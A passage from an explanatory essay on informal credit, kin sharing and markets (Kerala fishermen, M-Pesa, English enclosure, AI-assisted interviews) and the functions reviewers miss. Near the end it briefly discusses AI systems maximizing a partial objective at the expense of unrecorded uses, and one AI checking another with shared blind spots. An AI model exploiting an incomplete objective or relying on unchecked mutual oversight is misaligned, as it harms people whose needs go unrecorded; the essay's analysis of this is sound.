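Jensen recognized that phones would not have helped fishermen who had to sell to whoever had lent them money. He wrote that fishermen in the area reported no such obligations and that neither buyers nor sellers colluded. For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015), Srinivasan and Burrell carried out 80 interviews in Kerala in 2012, many of them at Chaliyam, one of the markets in Jensen's survey. They accepted his results on prices but found that some fishermen did have to sell to their lenders and that buyers sometimes colluded to keep prices down.

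They also found that credit partly determined who could use the news of a better price. The largest boats, with crews of 45 to 50, needed money from several investors, and an investor typically auctioned the boat's catch. Owners chose investors at different beaches so that they would have an auctioneer wherever they landed. They phoned these auctioneers rather than strangers who might pay more. Smaller boats usually had one main investor, at their home beach. One owner had sold elsewhere only five or six times in a year, and only because he had been fishing nearby.

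Earlier reforms had helped create this freedom. Middlemen used to lend money to boat owners and then buy their fish at whatever price the middlemen chose. From the 1980s, fishermen's cooperatives offered loans and hired auctioneers to get better prices. By the time phones arrived, informal credit and years of organizing had already given many boat owners more than one place to sell.

The two accounts may differ partly because credit arrangements changed in the decade between the studies. Jacques Steyn raised a stronger objection, arguing that licences and auctioneers' credit tied fishermen to a single landing place. In 2016 the technology writer Wayan Vota promoted this argument and called the Kerala story a lie, but in *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?* (2026) he now accepts that phones paid off where fishermen could sell to someone else. He says Srinivasan and Burrell found that Jensen's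 results held in north Kerala but generally not in the south, where credit tied fishermen down. Steyn's objection is hard to reconcile with Jensen's data for the north, where about a third of the boats began selling at other beaches once they had phones.

### Sending money home in Kenya

Phones can also strengthen the ties themselves. M-Pesa, which lets Kenyans send money by mobile phone, started in 2007, and at least 70 percent of households were using it within seven years, according to MIT News. Before M-Pesa, if a family's maize crop failed, a son in Nairobi who wanted to help might have had to carry the money home or trust someone else with it, so a small gift was hardly worth the trouble. Now he can send it in a minute.

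Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, followed households as the share using M-Pesa grew from 43 to 70 percent. After a setback, households without it cut their consumption by 7 percent, while users' consumption did not fall. Users received more money, and from a wider range of people. According to a summary of the study by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action (2017), users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive such money. The money came to between 6 and 10 percent of annual consumption over six months.

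People who sign up for M-Pesa may differ from those who don't, for example by having richer relatives. To address this, Jack and Suri also used the fourfold growth in M-Pesa agents, the shopkeepers who exchange cash for phone credit, because this growth made the service easier to reach in some places than others. The comparison alone cannot show whether people without M-Pesa received less help than before because their relatives had switched to sending money by phone.

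A companion study by Jack, Ray and Suri (2014), *Transaction Networks*, found that M-Pesa users' active networks covered larger distances and involved more giving in both directions. M-Pesa could therefore help families through a regional drought, which village insurance handles badly, without replacing the relatives who provided the money.

### A second buyer or an eighth

In an October 2026 article that draws on several older studies, Vota argues that digital tools raised farmers' incomes substantially only when they gave farmers a second buyer. A 2025 review found that digital advice and information raised farmers' incomes by 6 percent on average, but five of the ten studies it used found no significant change. In West Bengal, researchers told potato farmers in randomly chosen villages the wholesale price. The farmers' average selling price did not change, because they could still sell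 only to village middlemen.

In Karnataka, an online platform let traders from elsewhere bid in every state market. The price of unmilled rice rose by 5 percent, and researchers, one of whom worked for the company that ran the platform, estimated that farmers' profits rose by between 36 and 159 percent. Such large gains are possible when margins are thin. A farmer who spends 90 to grow rice worth 100 makes 10, so a 5 percent price increase raises her profit by half. The prices of cotton and two kinds of pulses did not change. The researchers thought this was partly because a few traders dominated the buying of those crops and continued to do so online.

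Vota wants funders to count how many buyers a farmer has before a project and how many she will have after it. The Rwandan results suggest that funders should also ask what the existing buyers do for her. With a second buyer, a farmer no longer has to accept whatever the first one offers. An eighth buyer adds little to the price, about 1 percent in Rwanda, but gives her another place to sell cherries she grew with a different mill's fertilizer. The same software could therefore help a farmer who has one buyer and no credit, and harm one who relies on seven buyers for loans.

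### Why some arrivals did more harm

| What arrived | What people could newly do | Informal dealings | Measured effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfinance in southern India | Borrow from outside the community | Fewer ties, even between unlikely borrowers | Unlikely borrowers less able to smooth consumption |
| Another coffee mill in Rwanda | Sell to a rival of the mill that helped them | Fewer loans and delayed payments | Farmers' coffee revenue down about 8% |
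| Phones in Kerala | Compare prices before landing | Jensen did not count ties | Profits up 8%, consumer prices down 4% |
| M-Pesa in Kenya | Send money to distant relatives cheaply | More people sending help | Users' consumption steady after a shock |

M-Pesa made it cheaper to help a relative, so people did more of it, whereas microfinance offered loans that people might otherwise have sought from neighbours. This difference probably matters, but it does not explain everything. The savings accounts in Nepal and Kenya also gave people an alternative to relying on one another, yet they seem to have strengthened their ties.

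How long people have to trust each other may also matter. A sardine seller who agrees on a price at sea needs the buyer to keep his word for only an hour or two. A coffee farmer who receives fertilizer before the harvest and her last payment after it depends on promises that last for months. A rival buyer has much more time to disrupt the coffee arrangement, so limited commitment is a bigger problem there.

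These explanations come from a handful of cases whose results are already known, so they are hypotheses to test on new cases. The studies also measured different things. Jensen's survey recorded catches and prices, so it would not have shown whether a fisherman lost touch with his neighbours because he now landed his boat 20 kilometres away. Economists would also have missed the harm from microfinance in Hyderabad if they had judged it only by what borrowers paid for their loans.

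### The shop that keeps a notebook

Companies such as Blinkit and Zepto deliver groceries in Indian cities, often within minutes. They compete with small neighbourhood shops, many of which let regular customers buy on credit and pay at the end of the month. The cases above suggest how delivery could affect this credit, but what follows is inferred from them and is not a finding about these companies.

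A family that runs out of money before payday cannot easily replace the shop with an app that requires payment on delivery. The family still has good reason to settle its bill, so delivery apps may do little to weaken the shopkeeper's trust in it. The greater danger is that customers who can pay at once will leave. Suppose a shop has 100 families who pay cash and spend 1,500 rupees a month each, and 50 who buy on account and spend 1,200. It keeps 10 percent of its sales, or 21,000 rupees, and needs 20,000 to stay open. If 10 of the cash families switch to an app, the shop keeps only 19,500 and eventually closes. The 50 families who bought on account then lose their credit, although none of them used the app.

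The outcome could be much better. The shopkeeper might raise prices a little, deliver groceries himself or let customers order by phone. Some families who buy on credit might also be paying so much more for groceries at his shop that they would be better off leaving. The delivery company's data could not show whether families were worse off, because those most at risk are not its customers. Their debts are recorded in the shopkeeper's notebook. The best evidence would be what those families ate in the last week of the month, before and after the shop closed.

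## What informal institutions cost and whom they shut out

The shopkeeper's notebook lists the families who buy on credit, but not the families he has refused. It also doesn't show how much more his regular customers pay for rice than they would elsewhere. Costs like these go unrecorded as easily as benefits do, so a gap in the records is not by itself a reason to keep an arrangement.

Someone who wanted to end such arrangements could argue that helping kin works like a tax on success, because whoever earns more has to give more, and that it ties people to places where they earn less. They could add that members save good jobs and good terms for one another without consulting the outsiders who lose by this, and that old rules can stop a whole village from adopting better methods. Sharing was worth about 5 percent of income in the example of the two farming households, so a fairly small hidden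 loss of income would outweigh it. Researchers have found evidence for each part of this argument, though none of it involves AI reviewers, and some of it also gives reasons not to remove the arrangements.

### Hiding money from relatives

Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, tested whether people in 26 villages in western Kenya would give up some income to keep the rest secret. Each participant received either 80 or 180 shillings. Everyone knew that half of them had the larger sum, but not which half. They divided the money between a safe cup and a risky one. A coin toss decided whether the money in the risky cup grew fivefold or disappeared, so each shilling in it returned 2.5 on average.

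Some villagers could keep their results private. Others had to tell the whole room how much they had risked and whether they had won, though nobody learned how much was in the safe cup. If a woman risked 120 shillings, she revealed that she had received 180 rather than 80. If she risked only 80, she could pass for someone who had received 80 and keep the other 100 secret. But risking 40 shillings less reduced her expected earnings by 40 × 1.5, or 60 shillings, which was more than half a day's pay for an unskilled worker.

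Women with the larger sum were about 10 percentage points more likely to risk 80 or less when they had to announce the result. For women with close relatives in the room, the increase was about 42 points. A husband's presence made no clear difference. Men did not hide money in this way, possibly because they faced less pressure or did not notice that they could.

A third group could pay between 10 and 60 shillings to avoid the announcement. Of those who could afford it, 30 percent paid, and they gave up 15 percent of their winnings on average. Jakiela and Ozier estimate that women expected to lose about 4 percent of any visible income to relatives and neighbours, and about twice that if kin were watching. An expected loss of 4 percent doesn't explain paying 15 percent to avoid it, so either the pressure varies a lot between people or some had other reasons for wanting privacy.

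The experiment used windfalls, and people may feel freer to ask a neighbour for a share of a windfall than for a share of her wages. In villages where women hid more, people also owned fewer durable goods and used less fertilizer, but poverty could be a cause of the hiding as well as a result.

### A wage nobody could ask for

Carranza, Donald and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Tax*, studied the wages of 474 people, nearly all women, who peeled cashew nuts in two factories in Côte d'Ivoire and were paid a fixed amount per kilo. On average, they gave 25 to 35 percent of their income to people outside their households. About three-quarters expected more requests for money if they worked harder and earned more.

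The researchers offered some randomly chosen workers a private savings account that stayed locked for up to nine months. Workers could deposit only earnings above their previous average. A worker who used to earn 20,000 francs every two weeks and now earned 23,000 still took home at least 20,000 in cash and could lock away up to 3,000. Her relatives could ask for as much as before, but she could truthfully say that she had no access to the locked money.

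Of the workers who received the offer, 43 percent accepted. Average earnings rose by 9.4 percent among all workers who received the offer, including those who declined (p = 0.025), partly because workers seem to have missed fewer days. The two groups had earned different amounts at the start, so the researchers compared changes in earnings. The result was similar when they excluded the batch of workers responsible for the difference.

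The accounts might have worked by helping people resist spending, so a second experiment compared two kinds. One was private. With the other, the bank would text people the worker knew to say that she had savings and, later, that she could soon withdraw them. Sixty percent took the private account and 14 percent the public one. Workers offered the private account earned 8.8 percent more (p = 0.063). Nearly all those who refused the public account said it would bring more requests for money. The texts may have drawn more attention to a worker's savings than an ordinary payday does, which would exaggerate the difference.

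Carranza and colleagues found no fall in what workers gave to others. The accounts therefore eased a real burden of sharing without ending the practice, which weakens the case for removing it. An AI system with the factory's records could have calculated that workers missed about a third of their shifts, but it would have had to ask them to learn that some saw little point in earning more.

### Good insurance and forgone jobs

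Sharing can also discourage people from moving to better jobs. In 2004–05, Indian workers with little schooling earned about 47 percent more in cities than in villages, or 27 percent more after allowing for prices. Yet only about 5 percent of men had moved from the countryside to a city, compared with 14 percent in Brazil, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Why is labor mobility in India so low?*

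Munshi and Rosenzweig (2015) argue in *Networks and Misallocation* that good village insurance discourages families from sending sons to work in the city. Members of a sub-caste, a group within which people marry, help one another across many villages. When a family's son leaves for the city, the others can't see what he earns. They also can't easily punish the family for refusing to contribute, because it can rely on his wages. They therefore offer the family less help, which is a greater loss when the insurance works well.

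Munshi and Rosenzweig compared families within the same caste, because caste networks exist all over rural India and there was no population without them to compare against. Families that were rich by their caste's standards, who gain least from sharing, were more likely to have a son in the city, while families with riskier farm incomes were less likely to. The second result is more persuasive, because without the network a risky farm would be a good reason to have someone earning elsewhere. Another economist, Alwyn Young, had argued that such wage gaps reflect differences in skill. Munshi and Rosenzweig reply that his theory implies a lot of migration in India, where there is little.

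Their explanation requires families to be fairly cautious. Suppose a household on its own has an even chance of earning 100 or 40, and a son who brings in half of this could earn 27 percent more in town, raising the household's income by 13.5 percent. By the logarithmic measure, the household's uninsured income is worth as much as a guaranteed 63.2 if he stays and 71.7 if he goes. Perfect insurance at home would give it 70, so he should go. A more cautious family might value the same gamble at only 57. His city wage would raise that to about 65, which is still less than 70, so he should stay.

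In the researchers' simulations, a 50 percent improvement in risk sharing for families with migrants raised migration from 4 to 9 percent. Giving only wealthy families access to credit also increased migration but hurt their poorer caste-mates. As some wealthy families left, the network had fewer people to share risks, and its members redistributed less to keep the remaining wealthy families from leaving. A reviewer who counted only the migrants' higher wages would miss both losses.

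### Jobs for members

People also find city jobs through their caste networks. Ideas for India reports a survey in which 70 percent of parents in blue-collar work and about 35 percent of white-collar professionals had received a referral from a member of their caste. Referrals are about as common in other countries. But if a foreman fills a vacancy by asking his cousins, a man from a caste with nobody at the factory may never hear of it, and a study of the people who work there will not include him.

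Job networks that shut women out could also hold men back. The same two economists' 2006 study used a survey from Bombay, where working-class caste networks mainly found jobs for men. Boys from these castes kept going to schools that taught in Marathi, which led to the jobs their fathers and uncles could offer. The networks had little to offer girls, who moved more quickly into English-language schools. After India opened its economy in the 1990s, English led to better-paid office work, which was harder to get for boys who had been taught in Marathi.

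Ending the exclusion without ending the benefit may be difficult. If anyone could have sold cattle around Ibadan, a butcher who defaulted on a Hausa landlord could have bought elsewhere. Other restrictions do less for trust. The market in Gaodianzi could probably have let people from outside the secret society weigh pigs and measure grain without anyone losing access to credit.

### Do traders fix prices?

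Traders who tell one another about bad debts can just as easily agree on a price. The evidence that they do varies by trade. In Kenya, the economists Lauren Bergquist and Michael Dinerstein (2020) reduced maize traders' costs in randomly chosen markets and found that customers received only about a fifth of the saving. From this and customers' responses to discounts, they concluded that traders behaved as if they set prices together, with a typical markup of 39 percent. Paying new traders to enter barely changed prices.

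Lorenzo Casaburi and Tristan Reed (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about cocoa in Sierra Leone. They paid a bonus to some traders but not others, compared the prices each group then paid farmers and the amounts it bought, and found that farmers were selling in a competitive market. Accounts of Kerala's fish buyers conflict in the same way.

A wide margin may include interest, as the credit price of cattle did in Ibadan, so it does not prove collusion. Comparing cash and credit prices would separate the interest from the rest of the margin. Even where traders do fix prices, banning those traders may make things worse if nobody else will lend, as happened with cooking oil in Bangladesh.

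### More wheat and fewer owners

England's open fields show that ending an old arrangement can bring people large but uneven gains. Villagers managed the fields and common land by shared norms, with some help from manorial courts. A farmer who wanted to try a new crop rotation often needed his neighbours' agreement. Enclosing a whole parish into consolidated farms, one for each owner, required every landowner's consent unless Parliament passed an enclosure act, which it did for parishes where the owners of three-quarters of the land, by value, were in favour.

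*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) estimates the effects of enclosure acts between 1750 and 1830. Parishes with more to gain were more likely to petition, so comparing enclosed parishes with others would be misleading. But a committee of mostly local members of Parliament checked each bill against a long list of procedural rules, and bills often failed for breaking them. The paper therefore uses the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes, which would have faced similar committees, to predict whether a parish would be enclosed. This works if the committees' decisions about neighbouring parishes had no other connection with the parish's farming.

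They found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent. Farmers planted more turnips and adopted crop rotations that restored the soil, and roads improved. Inequality in land values also rose by 22 Gini points, compared with an average of 74. The Gini scale runs from 0, where all holdings are equal, to 100, where one owner has everything.

The 45 percent estimate applies to parishes where enclosure depended on the committee's decision. Many other parishes had already enclosed much of their land and had less to gain. Across all parishes, the estimated effect was 75 to 78 percent smaller, or about 10 to 11 percent, which is close to the loss McCloskey attributed to scattered plots. Even this smaller estimate includes the effects of other changes that came with enclosure, such as new roads, as well as private ownership.

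Poorer villagers often lost out when commons were enclosed, because some rights to the land were hard to prove and some brought no compensation. Enclosing land was also expensive, and owners who could not borrow might have to sell. A brief from the Cato Institute (2023) cites earlier research which found that the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire fell by 21 percent in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others.

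Suppose a parish produces 1,000 a year, of which cottagers get 50 by grazing cows on the common. Enclosure raises output to 1,100, all of which goes to the landowners, so they gain 150. They could pay the cottagers 60 a year and still be 90 better off. Output rises by 10 percent whether or not they pay, so a review based only on output will approve enclosure either way.

James C. Scott recognized that local custom could be unjust. In *Seeing Like a State*, he describes French lords enlarging the baskets in which peasants paid their dues in grain, and cites an estimate that the bushel grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. A standard measure protected peasants from this. Scott also says that the modern state's ability to count people made public health campaigns and welfare possible, and that he is not arguing against planning in general. In his account, the worst planning disasters needed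 four things at once: a state able to reorganize society on paper, extreme confidence in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist.

### Does survival show usefulness?

Open fields lasted for centuries, yet yields rose when they ended. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a custom must be useful because it has survived. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Jon Elster attacked the same reasoning in Marxists who assumed that every institution in a capitalist society survives because it serves capitalism. If an institution seemed to harm capitalists, these Marxists could always say that it helped capitalists in the long run.

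Elster objected that a benefit explains why a practice lasts only if the benefit helps to keep the practice going. Anyone who offers such an explanation has to show how. For news at a Sichuan market, it might work like this:

1. People who come to trade stop at a teahouse and hear the news.
2. The news gives them a reason to come back on the next market day, even if they have little to buy.
3. Some of them buy something anyway, which keeps the stallholders in business.
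4. The market survives, and people go on hearing news there.

If villagers would have come just as often without the news, it is still a benefit, but it does not explain the market's survival.

*How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) separates the question of why something exists from the question of what it does now, which people often confuse. A knife can tighten a loose screw, but that is not why anyone made it. A reviewer deciding whether to close a market mainly needs to know what the market does now. Elster's objection therefore defeats the argument from survival, but it does not weaken any direct evidence that people get news or credit there.

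*Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton 1996) uses a mathematical model to show that an informal arrangement can last even when everyone would be better off without it. People in the model either trade favours with a partner they know or buy and sell for money. Trading favours saves them from searching, but they can get only what their partner produces. When most people trade favours, the market has few buyers and sellers and works badly. Partners are then reliable, because anyone who cheats and loses a partner has no good alternative. The market works well when most people use it, but partners then have less reason to keep their promises.

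A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Let *m* be the share of people who use the market, which gives each of them a benefit of 10*m*. Trading favours gives each person a benefit of 6 − 2*m* in one town and 12 − 8*m* in another, where a partner's goods meet more of a person's needs. Newcomers choose whichever option benefits them more.

| | Each person's payoff if all trade favours | Each person's payoff if all use the market | Market takes over if its starting share is above |
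|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 6 | 10 | 50% |
| Second town | 12 | 10 | 67% |

If 40 percent of people in the first town use the market, they get 4, while people who rely on favours get 5.2. Newcomers choose favours, the market shrinks, and everyone ends up with 6 when they could have had 10. If 80 percent of people in the second town use the market, they get 8, while people who rely on favours get 5.6. People stop exchanging favours, although everyone could have had 12 by relying on them.

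A resident of the first town would refuse to give up her connections, and she would be right as long as everyone else kept theirs. A reviewer who asked people one at a time would therefore conclude that the arrangement should stay. Kranton gives the example of Cairo, where people find jobs and housing through connections because it is hard to find them any other way, and it is hard partly because so many people use connections. Her model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

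Peter Ho, who studies land tenure in China, has more confidence in institutions that last. According to his "credibility thesis," they persist because of the function they perform, whatever outsiders think of their form. People with conflicting interests try to shape the rules, and the result is never quite what anyone intended. The thesis offers an explanation for why imported reforms often fail to take hold and how China grew so quickly without secure private ownership of land.

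Ho's thesis is a useful warning against judging an institution by how closely it resembles a textbook model. But if survival were the only sign of credibility, the thesis could never be proved wrong. Testing it requires a separate measure of whether people support the institution, such as how often they fight over it or try to get around it. It also matters whose purposes the institution serves. The growing French bushel, for example, served the purposes of the lords.

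These views predict different things, so evidence can help to decide between them in a particular case:

| Why the practice lasts | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Its benefits keep people taking part | It is strongest where people need the benefit most, and it weakens when they can get the benefit elsewhere |
| Nobody wants to leave alone | People would leave if others did, and similar places have settled into different arrangements |
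| Some people can block a change | Those who bear the costs want it to end, and it ends soon after the others lose their veto |

Caste insurance fits the first explanation fairly well, because the families with the riskiest incomes were the least likely to send a son away. The open fields partly fit the third, because thousands of parishes enclosed their land once Parliament no longer required every owner to agree. More than one explanation can apply to the same practice.

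A more direct test would be to offer the cashew workers private accounts that could hold all of their wages. How much their giving fell would show roughly how much of it was due to pressure from relatives, but a large drop might leave some of those relatives without school fees or medicine. Carranza and colleagues limited the accounts to new earnings partly to avoid that risk.

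## How to find unrecorded functions before removing an arrangement

Taking an arrangement away is the most direct way to learn what it does, but the people who depend on it bear the cost of the experiment. A reviewer should therefore learn as much as possible by asking and watching first, then remove the arrangement in only a few places. The cases so far suggest six steps, though nobody has tested them as a package:

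1. Ask who uses the arrangement in a bad year. Questions about the last drought or serious illness can uncover loans and gifts that a few good years of accounts leave out. But people forget, and those who fared worst may have moved away or died.
2. Map ties among users and non-users. In Hyderabad, a survey of the microfinance lender's customers would have missed much of the harm.
3. Observe on site. A visitor may notice things nobody thinks to mention, such as the regulars at a livestock mart checking who hasn't turned up.
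4. Withdraw the arrangement in a few randomly chosen places. If officials choose the places themselves, they may pick ones that were already failing, and nobody can then tell what the withdrawal did.
5. Wait through a bad season, because insurance has little visible effect in a good one.
6. Keep the means to restore it. Bangladesh's oil traders could come back because they still had their money and knew which wholesalers paid, whereas the old Makola site in Accra became a car park.

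### Estimating a network from counts

Mapping ties is usually expensive because a full survey requires listing every household, asking each one to name the people it deals with, and matching those names to the list. *Using Aggregated Relational Data to feasibly identify network structure without network data* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2017) proposes asking for counts instead. A typical question is how many of the households you know include an adult who had typhoid, malaria or cholera in the past six months. The answers are called aggregated relational data.

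Interviewers ask about 30 percent of households five to eight such questions, and a quick census counts the households with each trait. Suppose a village has 200 households, of which 10 have twins, 20 have a government employee and 30 have five or more children. A woman who knows 3, 6 and 9 of these, or 18 out of 60, probably knows about 30 percent of the village, or 60 households. If she knew 3, 12 and 3, her total would be the same, but she would seem to share a social circle with the government employees.

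A statistical model uses both kinds of information. It gives each household *i* a sociability, νᵢ, and a position, zᵢ, on an imaginary sphere, where households that are close together are more likely to know each other:

probability that *i* and *j* are linked ∝ exp(νᵢ + νⱼ + ζ zᵢ·zⱼ)

Here ζ measures how much closeness matters. The model uses the census to estimate ν and z for households that nobody interviewed. A computer then draws many possible networks from the resulting probabilities and averages over those networks.

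Breza and colleagues put the method's cost for 120 villages at $34,512, compared with $189,164 for a full survey. They tested it on Karnataka villages whose networks they already knew, using calculations of the counts people would have given. The estimates came close to the true number of ties for each household, but the method was worse at identifying the best-connected tenth of households. It got 47 percent of them right among the households that supplied counts and 29 percent among all households, where guessing would get 10 percent. Real answers would also contain mistakes that the calculated counts did not, and *Evaluating Aggregated Relational Data Models with Simple Diagnostics* (2026) warns that such problems can bias the results before any modelling begins.

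The method cannot show whether two particular households know each other. It might estimate a 30 percent chance that they do, and interviewing more people would not settle the question. For the same reason, it is poor at finding go-betweens and at counting the separate groups in a network. This is a serious limitation when reviewing a market, because one matchmaker may be the only link between two valleys. To find her, the reviewer has to ask people for names or spend time observing in the teahouse.

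Existing records can sometimes replace a survey. *Networked wealth and mortality in the Agincourt Health and Demographic Surveillance System* (2026) uses South African records that identify each person's mother, father and spouse. It links these records into a network of related households to separate the effect of a household's own wealth on deaths from the effect of its relatives' wealth. Such records show who is related, though they can't show which relatives help.

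### Closing four markets out of twelve

Suppose an AI review recommends closing all 12 of a district's periodic markets because their fees do not cover their costs. Before acting, the district asks households what they did in the drought four years ago. One in five bought food on credit from a stallholder during the drought, compared with one in twenty last year. Counts of acquaintances show that families who seldom go to market know nearly as many people as those who go every week. An observer sees traders settle two quarrels over debts in one morning.

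The district then draws lots to choose which four markets to close. There are 495 ways to choose 4 markets out of 12, so if closing them made no difference, the four closed areas would be the four worst off only once in 495 times. A district that closed two markets out of six would have only 15 possible pairs, so even the clearest result would arise by chance one time in 15. A small district should therefore run the trial jointly with its neighbours.

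After two years, average spending on food is the same in both groups. But among families with a serious illness, it has fallen by 15 percent where the market closed and by 5 percent where it stayed open. Illness strikes some families every year, so the district can detect this loss without waiting for a disaster. The effects of drought are harder to detect. If one year in five is dry, a three-year trial has only a 49 percent chance of including a drought, and the district would need an 11-year trial for a 90 percent chance. Few governments will wait that long, so most will have to rely partly on what people remember about the last drought.

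The trial would still miss several things:

- Traders walk from market to market. Closing one costs them a day's sales and may weaken the markets that stay open, which makes the closures look less harmful than they are.
- Families near a closed market can walk to an open one. Closing all 12 would remove that option, so the total harm could be much more than three times the harm from closing four.
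- A girl who is six when her market closes will not marry for a decade or more, so the trial will end long before anyone knows whether her family had fewer matches to choose from.
- Stallholders who hear that any market might close have less reason to lend in all 12, because the loans depend on both sides expecting to meet again. The trial could damage credit in the very markets it uses for comparison.
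- People who lend illegally will probably not tell an interviewer.

### Can AI do the asking?

Interviews are the slowest part of the early steps, and AI is making them much cheaper. For *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built a chat-based interviewer, and trained sociologists judged its transcripts comparable to what an average human expert could have achieved in the same kind of chat. When the system asked Americans what gave their lives meaning, they wrote 142 percent more words than people who typed answers into blank boxes. They also mentioned pets about as often as religion, and someone writing a questionnaire might not have thought to include pets. In interviews before an election in France, some voters said they preferred an AI because it would not judge them, so AI interviewers might also help when the subject is debt.

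Direct comparisons with human interviewers are less conclusive. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to text-chat interviews with either an AI or a trained but non-expert human. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65 percent more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They also discarded the AI's four interviews from the first day, when it malfunctioned. Their model was very small by current standards, so an AI would probably do better in a similar study today. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the same system, says the results by no means show that AI can replace expert interviewers.

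Interviewing large numbers of people is no longer very difficult. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic used its own AI interviewer to question 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. But they were all users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, according to the company's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. A survey that recruits participants this way would miss the farmers with the most reason to rely on a stallholder's credit.

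Reaching those farmers brings other problems. Innovision's *Can AI Voice Assistants Really Replace Enumerators in Field Interviews?* describes a system that repeated the same question to a confused farmer three times, until a human put it more simply. Current language models can easily rephrase a question, so this was more a flaw in that particular system than the general failing of AI that Innovision takes it to be. Language may be a more lasting problem. In a presentation on the World Bank's website, Sayouti points out that transcription software works poorly for languages with little recorded data, and that survey supervisors often don't speak those languages either. Transcription errors would then be most common in the languages reviewers are least likely to know.

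### Can headquarters know what the village knows?

If asking people becomes easy enough, an official in the capital might come to know as much about a market as the people who use it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners could never gather this "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place," because it is scattered among many people and keeps changing. He thought such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics," a line quoted in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* in the Khaleej Times. James C. Scott made a similar claim about *metis*, a Greek word he used for practical skill gained through long experience of one place.

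Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can own, and it lets headquarters take much more information into account at once. In their model, a company has *N* local managers, and headquarters can handle *K* of their businesses at a time. Coordination from the centre multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could produce alone. Once local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

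λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers, α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle only 50 businesses, λ must exceed 2.41. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the threshold falls to 1.20. But if managers cannot pass on their local knowledge, local ownership does better in the same model, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether Hayek was right that they cannot.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their examples from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to headquarters, which decided what each would stock. Both companies could quickly see from sales figures whether the centre had decided well. An official could not learn from such figures that a market's customers had stopped hearing about one another's troubles. Brynjolfsson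 and Hitzig also accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times. Mutual insurance matters most under those conditions.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has its own know-how, in areas such as marketing and forecasting, which AI could pass to local people. A traders' committee with a good model might then document what its market does and challenge the official's figures. Walker, in *Context Engineering*, objects instead that the hard part is deciding what the AI needs to know. The VA reviewers' prompts, for example, never explained how a hospital works.

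Some knowledge seems hard to record only because nobody has asked for it. One of Scott's own examples is the advice Native Americans gave settlers in New England to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. That rule took generations to learn, but it fits in a sentence, and an AI interviewer could collect thousands of rules like it. Other facts aren't known to anyone. A wholesaler may not know whether he would forgive a trader's debt in a drought until one comes, and nobody in the district knows how many friendships a closure would end. Better interviews can't uncover these facts, so the reviewer would still need a trial.

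Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to take over work that people can measure and to make more work measurable. They sort tasks by how much it costs to automate them and how much it costs people to check the result:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
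| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Scoring a thousand village markets probably belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone, because the scoring takes little effort but checking the effects of the closures takes years. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to check another creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Two models that read the same fee records would both miss the cloth seller's loan. The paper is mainly theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect this problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

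### When recording does damage

Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse," in which experts turn their experience into data that trains their replacements. A cattle landlord in Ibadan who told an interviewer which butchers paid on time would have given away much of the knowledge that earned him his commission.

Officials can also use survey data to tax people. Chinese stallholders in the 1990s paid a much smaller share of their sales in tax than shops did, because officials could not easily monitor them. A survey of the credit stallholders gave would have made monitoring easier. Taxing both equally might be fair, but a trader who expects a tax bill has a reason to lie to the interviewer.

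Other data could help the police. *Scalable Community Detection in Massive Networks Using Aggregated Relational Data* (2021) says that asking people how many others they know in a group is useful partly because people may be reluctant to say they belong to a stigmatized group themselves. But the questions can still be sensitive. *Using Aggregate Relational Data to Infer Social Networks* (2025) lists questions about how many households you know where the police have arrested an adult or where a man has more than one wife. The census in Breza and colleagues' method also asks each household about its own traits, so a leak could identify people. Reviewers can reduce the danger by asking instead about traits such as having twins or owning a tractor, and by leaving the raw answers with independent researchers. Guven and colleagues ran their interviewer on their own computers partly so that no outside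 company would receive the transcripts.

Recording a favour can also change it. Meaning Alignment points out that evaluating a friendship can make it feel transactional. A ledger of the cattle that Maasai osotua partners give one another might encourage them to treat the gifts as debts. A reviewer can avoid listing who helped whom by measuring whether families keep eating when their income falls, as Townsend did in India, but the result won't show which arrangement protected them.

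### Correcting an incomplete objective

Some functions will remain unrecorded, and a system that maximizes a partial objective tends to take resources from whatever the objective omits. AI researchers have proposed penalizing such systems for large changes to things outside the objective.

The earlier example of a district with ten units of money and staff time shows how this works. The true value to residents is √x + √y, and the system sees only √x. Suppose the district starts with one unit in the recorded use, x, and nine in the unrecorded use, y. The system now loses *k* points for each unit it moves out of y:

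| Penalty, k | Recorded use, x | Unrecorded use, y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
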